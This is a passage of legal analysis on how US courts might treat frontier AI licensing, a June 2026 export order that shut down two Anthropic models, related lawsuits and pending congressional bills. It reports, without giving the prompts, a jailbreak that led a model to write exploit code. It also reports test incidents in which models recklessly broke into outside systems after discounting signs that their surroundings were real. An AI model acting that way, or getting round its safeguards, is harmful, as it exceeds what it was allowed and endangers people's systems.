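*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) supports intermediate scrutiny when the government has a reason unrelated to content. Congress feared both that China could collect Americans' data through TikTok and that it could secretly manipulate what they saw. The justices relied on data collection alone and found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would survive strict scrutiny anyway. The D.C. Circuit had also upheld the law, assuming that strict scrutiny applied. Congress could likewise justify a licence for frontier models mainly by the risks of theft, sabotage and loss of control, with findings strong enough to support the law even if a court disregards any concern about the content of their outputs.

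A rule about a model's capabilities may concern action or information. If officials refuse a licence because an agent can break into computer systems without help, the danger comes from what the software does, as in the DVD case. Salib and colleagues apply the same reasoning to every hazardous capability. They would uphold a rule that blocks a model if testers can defeat its safeguards and get a weapon design from it. They compare such a rule to a ban on open fires in a dry year, which incidentally stops protesters from burning effigies. They accept that a court should strike down a standard that officials had deliberately made impossible to meet.

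The fire analogy is less convincing for information. A burning effigy is as dangerous as any other fire, whatever it represents, but an answer about viruses is dangerous because of what it tells the reader. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to use international law. The government argued that the ban on aiding terrorists regulated conduct. The Supreme Court held that the activists would break the law only by communicating a message, so intermediate scrutiny was not enough. It upheld the ban under a more demanding standard. A court would probably treat a licence refused over pathogen instructions the same way.

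The government can argue for a lower standard in two ways. First, it can argue that such instructions are unprotected because courts allow punishment for speech that is part of a crime. But criminal law usually requires the speaker to know or intend something about the crime, and a developer who publishes weights does not know who will ask for instructions. Second, it can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which concerned a Texas law requiring websites with a large share of sexual material to check visitors' ages. By six votes to three, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the state could lawfully keep such material from children and the burden on adults was incidental. A duty to verify customers before giving them advanced virology help would look similar. But the Court relied on a settled rule that children have no right to pornography, and no such rule denies adults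 a right to virology help.

A rule is content-based if it favours or disfavours a subject or an opinion. Testing a model's answers does not by itself make a rule content-based. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that a city may treat signs that advertise something on the same site differently from other signs, even though an official has to read a sign to tell which kind it is. Except in the first row, the table assumes a court has accepted that the rule burdens speech.

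| What the rule concerns | Likely review | The government's chances |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights against theft | Rational basis | Very good |
| Training or release above a computing threshold | Intermediate scrutiny | Good with evidence of harm |
| A model's ability to attack computer systems by itself | Intermediate scrutiny | Good |
| Instructions for making a weapon | Strict scrutiny or close to it | Uncertain, and best for one tested model |
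| Political opinions or "harmful ideas" | Strict scrutiny | Very poor |

A release licence would also face the rules on prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect an approval scheme to satisfy them if it gives developers the procedural safeguards that courts require of licensing officials. Atkinson and colleagues are less confident, and warn that if the First Amendment covers models, a licence would survive only with the most persuasive justification.

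### Evidence of harm

Under strict scrutiny, courts have sometimes demanded much stronger evidence than *Turner* requires. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the studies showed only a correlation with aggression. But in *Humanitarian Law Project* it accepted the government's prediction that even peaceful training would help terrorists, and said that officials need not supply hard proof when trying to prevent harm to national security. A government defending an AI licence would want the judge to follow *Humanitarian Law Project*.

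Its most concrete evidence is the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests in 2026. In the four cases Anthropic had disclosed by 9 September, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

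These incidents would help the government justify rules on containment. The harm happened outside the laboratory, it did not depend on anyone reading the models' words, and the companies admitted it, so the government would not have to rely on forecasts. The incidents give less support to a licence for release, because the break-ins happened during testing, before an official who examined only finished models could have acted. A developer would add that a bad configuration should be remedied by isolating test systems better. The incidents are also not evidence that a chatbot's answers have helped anyone build a weapon.

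To support that claim, the government would need controlled trials. Researchers could give one group of novices the model and another only the internet, then compare how well each group does a harmless task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one. The internet group is essential because a model that only repeats a textbook adds no danger that a licence could remove. The government should also test models already on sale, because in 2011 the Court faulted California for restricting violent video games but not violent cartoons.

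Even a good trial does not show that a licence is necessary. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny but still struck down Massachusetts's 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics, because the state had not seriously tried milder measures such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. An AI agency would have to explain why filters, customer checks and account closures are not enough. For hosted models, it would need records of those measures failing. For open weights, it could show that users can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it, and researchers can demonstrate this on the model the developer wants to publish.

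## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

In June 2026 the federal government kept a frontier model off the market without a licensing statute or having to prove anything to a judge. The Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The department withdrew the order after 18 days. One customer sued, but no court decided whether the order was lawful.

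### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that could help an attacker. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

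The next day a well-known figure posted a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards, on X (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found another. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

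At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy and described its terms in a story reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary.

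The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, lost access along with commercial customers.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities,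 and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported that eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but anyone with the Amazon report could check its claim by giving the same prompts to other models. The government published no tests, but Sacks's position does not depend entirely on that report. Fable is Mythos behind a set of filters, so a broader way around them would expose abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The company has said that someone will probably find one eventually.

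Anthropic and the government continued to talk daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give officials early access to its most capable future models, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research.

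### A licence requirement for one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

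Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is a regulation, section 744.22, that allows a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking skills give that concern some factual basis. But Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner in every country, whatever they used the models for, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that. The government could answer that a narrower ban would not work because a spy can open an account from anywhere. It would then need evidence that Anthropic's checks on its customers were inadequate.

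The other provision is a clause in the 2018 Act that covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, which fits the letter well. But the clause applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same ability and whether officials had tested them against the same standard.

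Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global (2026) reported that, when asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he denied that the decision rested on a phone call. He said officials had evaluated the risks themselves. His claim that no review was needed is probably right for the military intelligence rule, which does not require agencies to consult each other before sending a letter. The lack of review is a problem under the emerging technology clause, unless the government had already identified models like Fable through the full process.

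### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Sending controlled technology out of the country is an export. The "deemed export" rule also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which it treats as an export to that person's home country. Releasing includes letting someone inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, and exchanging the technology in speech or writing.

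The order is easiest to defend as a control on the weights, which Rozenshtein regards as the technology itself. But Fable's weights never leave the servers that run it, so such a control would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers and not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein warned that this could shut out some of the people needed to fix the flaw, and Lutnick exempted them in his letter of 26 June.

A control on access is much harder to justify. A user types a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that neither a brief look at an item nor "theoretical or potential access" to technology is necessarily a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS also told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if no technology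 or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means asking a model enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce a model, officials can argue that selling answers gradually releases it. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that a skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison is good, although distillation, unlike recovering source code, has become a routine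 commercial technique. Even if the government won this point, it would support limits on suspiciously heavy use, not a ban on routine use by foreign nationals.

Rozenshtein raised a third possibility, that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item they cover, and those items can include equipment or software for cyberattacks. Step-by-step help with such an attack might qualify, and the model plainly "releases" its answer to the user. A letter requiring a licence before foreigners could get that kind of help would have a respectable legal basis. Lutnick's letter instead covered whole models, without identifying the controlled items they were necessary for. To defend it, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban could keep the dangerous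 answers from foreigners.

This theory would also give a developer a stronger free-speech claim. If the government defends its order by calling the answers "information," it comes close to admitting that it is licensing communication, and a judge would then consider strict scrutiny and prior restraint. The Cato Institute made a version of this objection a few days after the shutdown, arguing that export controls on whole models can harm speech more than official pressure over particular posts.

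A judge interpreting the Act would look for its best reading without deferring to the department, and would notice that the department's earlier opinions contradict its new position. Some justices might add that a power to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people requires clear authority from Congress. But a plaintiff may have trouble getting a court to decide these questions, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary judicial review of agency action. A plaintiff could still bring constitutional claims or argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers, but the Supreme Court in 2025 compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass" that rarely succeeds.

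Other statutes would not have given Lutnick a safer basis. The department's published control list no longer covered model weights, because the Trump administration had dropped the Biden-era rule that added them. IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind the failed tariffs, lets the Treasury restrict services to foreigners, and Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA orders face ordinary judicial review, and the statute protects trade in informational materials.

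### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose, California, built its drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Fable 5. The company is American, but some of its software developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown, it sued the government in the federal trial court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that falls behind during a suspension cannot catch up later. Anthropic did not join the suit.

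According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act. It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction.

The argument about informational materials depended on an exemption in IEEPA, but Lutnick had relied on the 2018 Act, which has no equivalent clause. The export regulations do exempt published software and technology, which the Harvard Law Review essay considers a plausible way out for Anthropic. I expect the department to answer that Anthropic had never published Fable, because anyone could subscribe to it but nobody outside the company could obtain the software and pass it on.

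Legion was well placed to bring the case, however, because it could trace its loss directly to the government, unlike the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The terms of Lutnick's order barred Legion's Canadian developers, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans. A customer with only American staff would have had to argue that a complete shutdown was the predictable result of an order about foreigners. That argument was also fairly strong, since Anthropic had said publicly that it was obeying a legal directive.

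Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the controls. This gave Legion the end to the order it had asked for, and it could not expect damages from the federal government. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

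Legion might have been able to argue that its case was not moot, since Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". But a judge could have answered that the order concerned two named models, one jailbreak and a flaw Anthropic had since fixed. Legion, a small company, had little reason to pay lawyers to argue the point once its developers were back at work.

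The encryption cases of the 1990s also ended when the government relaxed its rules, but Bernstein had won several rulings by then. Legion's case ended within weeks, without a ruling. The relaxed encryption rules applied to every programmer, while Lutnick's withdrawal in June 2026 covered only two models from one company, and other developers still did not know when they might receive a similar letter.

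### Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon

Anthropic did not sue over the export order, but it was already suing the government in a dispute over military use of Claude. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude in military operations since 2024. Anthropic's contracts forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before Hegseth's deadline.

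On 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department relied on two procurement laws. Challenges under one, a 2018 supply-chain security law, go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, where it claimed that the government was punishing it for protected speech. In the D.C. Circuit, it argued that the department had acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority and violated the Constitution, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds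 Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Lin ruled for Anthropic at an early stage of the case on 26 March. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other supply-chain-risk designation while it considered the case. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

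The final rulings also conflict. On 27 August Lin held that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government rather than a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. After reviewing the documents meant to justify it, she wrote, "The record is slim." On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems created a risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

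On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for taking key meanings from a dictionary when Congress's words point to different kinds of threat. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

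Anyone who goes to court in Washington to challenge a future export order on an AI model will have to contend with the September ruling, unless the full court replaces it. The government will cite it to show how much judges defer to officials' assessments of AI and national security. A developer can distinguish it fairly easily, because the statute in that case concerns what the military and its contractors use, while the June order restricted what everyone else could buy. The harm from the June order also extended beyond one company.

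A developer could instead follow Lin's reasoning and claim retaliation. Anthropic had some evidence for that in June. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order and linked it to his own decision to remove the company from the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. But a different department had issued the order, Amazon's researchers had found a real bypass, and Lutnick withdrew the order soon after Anthropic fixed the bypass. A company that the government had not blacklisted three months earlier would have much less evidence of retaliation.

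### Export controls as a substitute for a licence

Anthropic had better legal arguments against the export order than against the Pentagon, yet it sued only the Pentagon. It called the order a misunderstanding, thanked the administration for its partnership and negotiated. This was sensible for a company that had just filed for a stock market listing and had two new products offline. Negotiation brought them back online in less than three weeks, whereas the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's designation. A lawsuit would not have suspended the order automatically, so Anthropic would have had to keep obeying it or risk criminal penalties. Suing would also have antagonised the officials deciding whether to lift the order. Negotiations with the Pentagon had already failed, and Anthropic had less to lose by going to court.

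A small developer that received the same kind of letter might fare worse. It would be unlikely to get daily meetings with senior officials, and it might run out of money before the talks ended. It would also have fewer customers, and they would probably be less able to sue.

The order also changed the voluntary vetting system that President Trump had set up ten days earlier. At the July hearing, Kessler described BIS's powers as what companies face if they do not use the system. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limit. A plaintiff could cite Kessler's testimony and that launch as evidence that the voluntary system compels developers in practice. But OpenAI also called the limited launch the best route to wider availability, so a court could treat the launch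 as a business decision.

Export controls attract officials because they are quick and require no hearing, deadline or published standard, but that would also make them hard to defend as a general licensing system. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly version, in which BIS would publish a temporary control on all models with specified technical features. Developers would at least know in advance whether the rule covered them, and officials would have to treat similar models alike. The rule would not settle whether remote use of a model is an export.

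Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should write a framework with standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive had asked for something similar just before the order, saying the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on outside assessments, with protection against favouritism. While complying with the letter, the company also called for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

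Export law is also least useful against the publication of model weights, where a mistake by officials would matter most. The June order worked because Anthropic could switch off its own servers. If a developer has already published a model's weights, the exemption for published software and technology probably puts them beyond the regulations. A letter sent before publication would raise the constitutional question that the encryption cases left open.

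## The bills of 2023 to 2026, tested clause by clause

Since 2023, most sponsors of frontier AI bills in Congress have moved from approval licences to audits and emergency orders. This makes the bills easier to defend in court, but each current proposal still has clauses that a developer, a verifier or a state could challenge.

### How the proposals changed

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. A licence would depend on testing before release, risk management and incident reporting. The framework included no deadline, route of appeal or standard for refusing a licence, which are the first things a judge would look for.

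Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers before deployment. By naming the dangers, the bill would have limited officials' discretion far more than the 2023 framework did. It died when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

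Blumenthal and Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* of 2025 requires testing but not approval. Its easiest clause to challenge in court is the one that lets the Energy Department demand a model's weights. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so a developer could seek compensation if officials passed its weights to others. A court would probably uphold the demand itself. Officials could avoid most of the risk by testing the model on the developer's own machines.

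In the House, Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed, partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Their June discussion draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, the same day. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena,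 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have been negotiating their own bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) added that the draft would override state laws. While the text was still unreleased, Semafor called the senators' proposal the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold.

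Anthropic had circulated its own draft to a small number of congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put proposals that Anthropic had promoted for months into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak, and the company promised to revise it. Dario Amodei then outlined tougher legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

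The table compares these proposals with a full approval licence. Anthropic's row describes the leaked version.

| Design | Who is covered | What needs permission | Legal standard | Burden of proof | Time limits | Reviewing court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for big firms | Nothing for developers, but verifiers need a licence and an order can suspend a model | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary at the department's hearing, the developer in court | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Federal trial court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
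| AI Kill Switch Act | Firms hosting models that cost over $100 million in computing, with at least $500 million in revenue from them | Nothing, but an order can shut a model down | A listed incident has occurred | Not stated | No expiry date | D.C. Circuit |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Nothing, unless a court blocks a model | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | The Commerce Department | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk | A federal court, before any block |
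| Amodei's outline | Frontier labs | Training that the government considers too risky | No bill text | No bill text | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days between generations | No bill text |
| Full approval licence | Developers above a threshold | Release, and sometimes training | Whatever safety test Congress sets | The applicant | A deadline, if Congress sets one | Probably the D.C. Circuit |

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

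Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The version before the U.S. House of Representatives defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or an escape from human control.

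Suppose a model would save 500 lives a year by speeding up drug research, but has a 1 percent chance each year of taking part in a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives a year, so the benefits outweigh the risk by fifty to one and a verifier could pass the model. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend it the same week, because the emergency clause leaves out benefits and a 1 percent chance may well be "material".

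The definition also leaves open whether a verifier should count all of a model's benefits or only those that existing models do not already provide. On the second reading, the first company to reach a given ability would pass the test more easily than the second, even if their models were equally dangerous. On either reading, the verifier must put a value on what a model tells people. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court called it "startling and dangerous" to decide whether the First Amendment covers speech by weighing its value against its social costs. That ruling would be a serious problem for a licence that depended on such a calculation, though it does not forbid a verifier to make one.

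An unfavourable assessment does not block a release under this bill, so a challenge to the standard would probably fail. A developer would have a better chance challenging the duty to publish the verifier's findings on its own website within 30 days. Those findings include a third party's opinion about disputed predictions, much like the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit thought California probably could not demand. I expect a court to uphold the duty to give the verifier access but to have more doubts about the duty to publish its opinion. The Commerce Department could easily avoid the second problem by publishing the redacted report itself.

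The standard also has a practical weakness. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and could license one only after finding that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. A rejected verifier could argue that the Under Secretary had no rational basis for preferring a competitor's unproven method. Congress could avoid this by making the test whether a verifier's methods are the best available.

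### The developer with $2 billion and few customers

The bill's extra duties depend on a company's size. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together meet the registration thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A "very large" developer, which must hire a verifier, has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the tiers as based on spending, but a developer must also meet the revenue test.

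An independent laboratory that had spent $2 billion in three years and earned $40 million would fall outside the "large" tier because it earned too little, however dangerous its models were. It would not have to register, publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit or send the government quarterly summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. It would still have to report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours, and publish a report when it released a frontier model, but not for a model it kept in-house. A rival that spent $1 billion and earned $51 million would have all of these duties.

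A laboratory that has spent $20 billion and earned $4 billion would also escape the verifier. The bill tells officials to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, not lower them to close either gap.

The rival with $51 million in revenue might claim that the revenue cutoff is irrational. It would probably lose, since a legislature can assume that companies with more revenue can better afford to comply. If a court treated the duties as burdens on speech, the exemption would help the rival more, as evidence that Congress was not pursuing safety consistently. Dropping the revenue test would fix the problem, and the exemption isn't needed because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

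The drafters should also correct their cross-references. Several, including one in the definition of "frontier developer", cite definitions by letter although the definitions are now numbered. A judge would normally overlook such an error, but violating an emergency order can bring ten years in prison, and courts resolve real doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

### A suspension under the FRONTIER Act, day by day

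Suppose the Secretary of Commerce serves a provisional order on 1 March because testers found that a model gives usable help with a pathogen. The Secretary decides that the danger leaves no time to warn the developer, and the order takes effect at once. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the department then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If the developer waits until the last day, the decision could come on 10 April, and the order would lapse on 15 April. The Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting until 14 July and renew that order every 90 days on fresh findings. The bill does not cap the number of renewals.

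At the hearing the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Under federal contracting rules, which use the same phrase, officials may suspend a contractor if they have enough information to reasonably believe it did something wrong. This is a low standard of proof, and the Secretary can choose the officer who applies it.

No court could hear an ordinary challenge before the final order, which might not come until 15 April. The developer would have to sue in the federal trial court in Washington. The judge must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for a ruling. The judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and the developer would have to prove that the Secretary acted unreasonably.

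If the *Freedman* safeguards apply, the FRONTIER Act's procedure fails them, because the government never has to go to court and prove its case. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), which concerned customs officers' seizure of allegedly obscene pictures, the Court upheld the statute by reading deadlines into it that gave the government 14 days to go to court and the court 60 more to decide. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to 45 days before a judge saw most claims.

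But the safeguards would apply only if the order restrains speech because of its content. They probably cover an order about instructions for making a pathogen, but probably not one about an agent that hacks into hospitals. A developer would do best to challenge the first kind of order as applied, and not the rest of the section. Congress could prevent that challenge by requiring the Secretary to file in court within 14 days and carry the burden of proof whenever an order rests on the content of a model's output to users.

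The claim that the developer should have had a hearing first is weaker. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld orders that closed dangerous surface mines before any hearing. But mine owners could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, whereas a developer might wait 30 days. A shorter deadline would be a small burden on the department, since it should already have its evidence.

Developers could also attack the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires the risk to be near but not the disaster. A model that might contribute to a disaster in ten years therefore poses a present risk. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary suspend almost any model with a dangerous ability, and renewals could turn the emergency power into a standing licence requirement. A court would probably read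 "imminent" more narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the justices relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to keep a very broad definition from covering a wife who had put irritants on a romantic rival's doorknob. The bill would be safer if it required that the harm be likely to occur before an ordinary proceeding could finish.

### Suing outside Washington

The bill gives the Washington court exclusive jurisdiction over lawsuits against emergency orders. Developers in California could not challenge these orders before local judges, and would have to argue under the D.C. Circuit's precedents, including its September ruling on Anthropic and the Pentagon. Congress may choose the court, so challenging that choice would not help them.

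Developers might get around the part of the subsection that names Washington. Another paragraph, which overrides the whole subsection, preserves "the jurisdiction of a court of the United States" over claims that the section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A Californian developer could therefore challenge the section's constitutionality before a judge in San Francisco on the day the order arrived, without waiting for a final order.

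The wording is less helpful to a developer that accepts the statute but claims that a particular order violates the First Amendment. The Supreme Court requires Congress to speak very clearly if it wants to bar constitutional claims, so a judge would probably allow the lawsuit, but the developer would lose days arguing about whether it can sue. Congress could settle this by adding "or an order issued under it".

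The bill would also let the government prosecute a person who wilfully violates a provisional order before any court has reviewed the order. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that the government cannot base a conviction on an administrative decision if the defendant had no meaningful chance of judicial review. Civil penalties are less open to this challenge, because the Attorney General has to sue for them.

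One clause protects developers by making the section the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still claim a different ground. Lutnick gave no reason for his export order in June, so Anthropic would have had to prove that such a risk was a substantial part of his motive. The protection would be much stronger if it covered any federal action that in effect withdraws a frontier model from American users.

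### An Under Secretary whom the Senate never confirms

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary alone. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires principal officers to be nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers, so this arrangement is lawful only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer.

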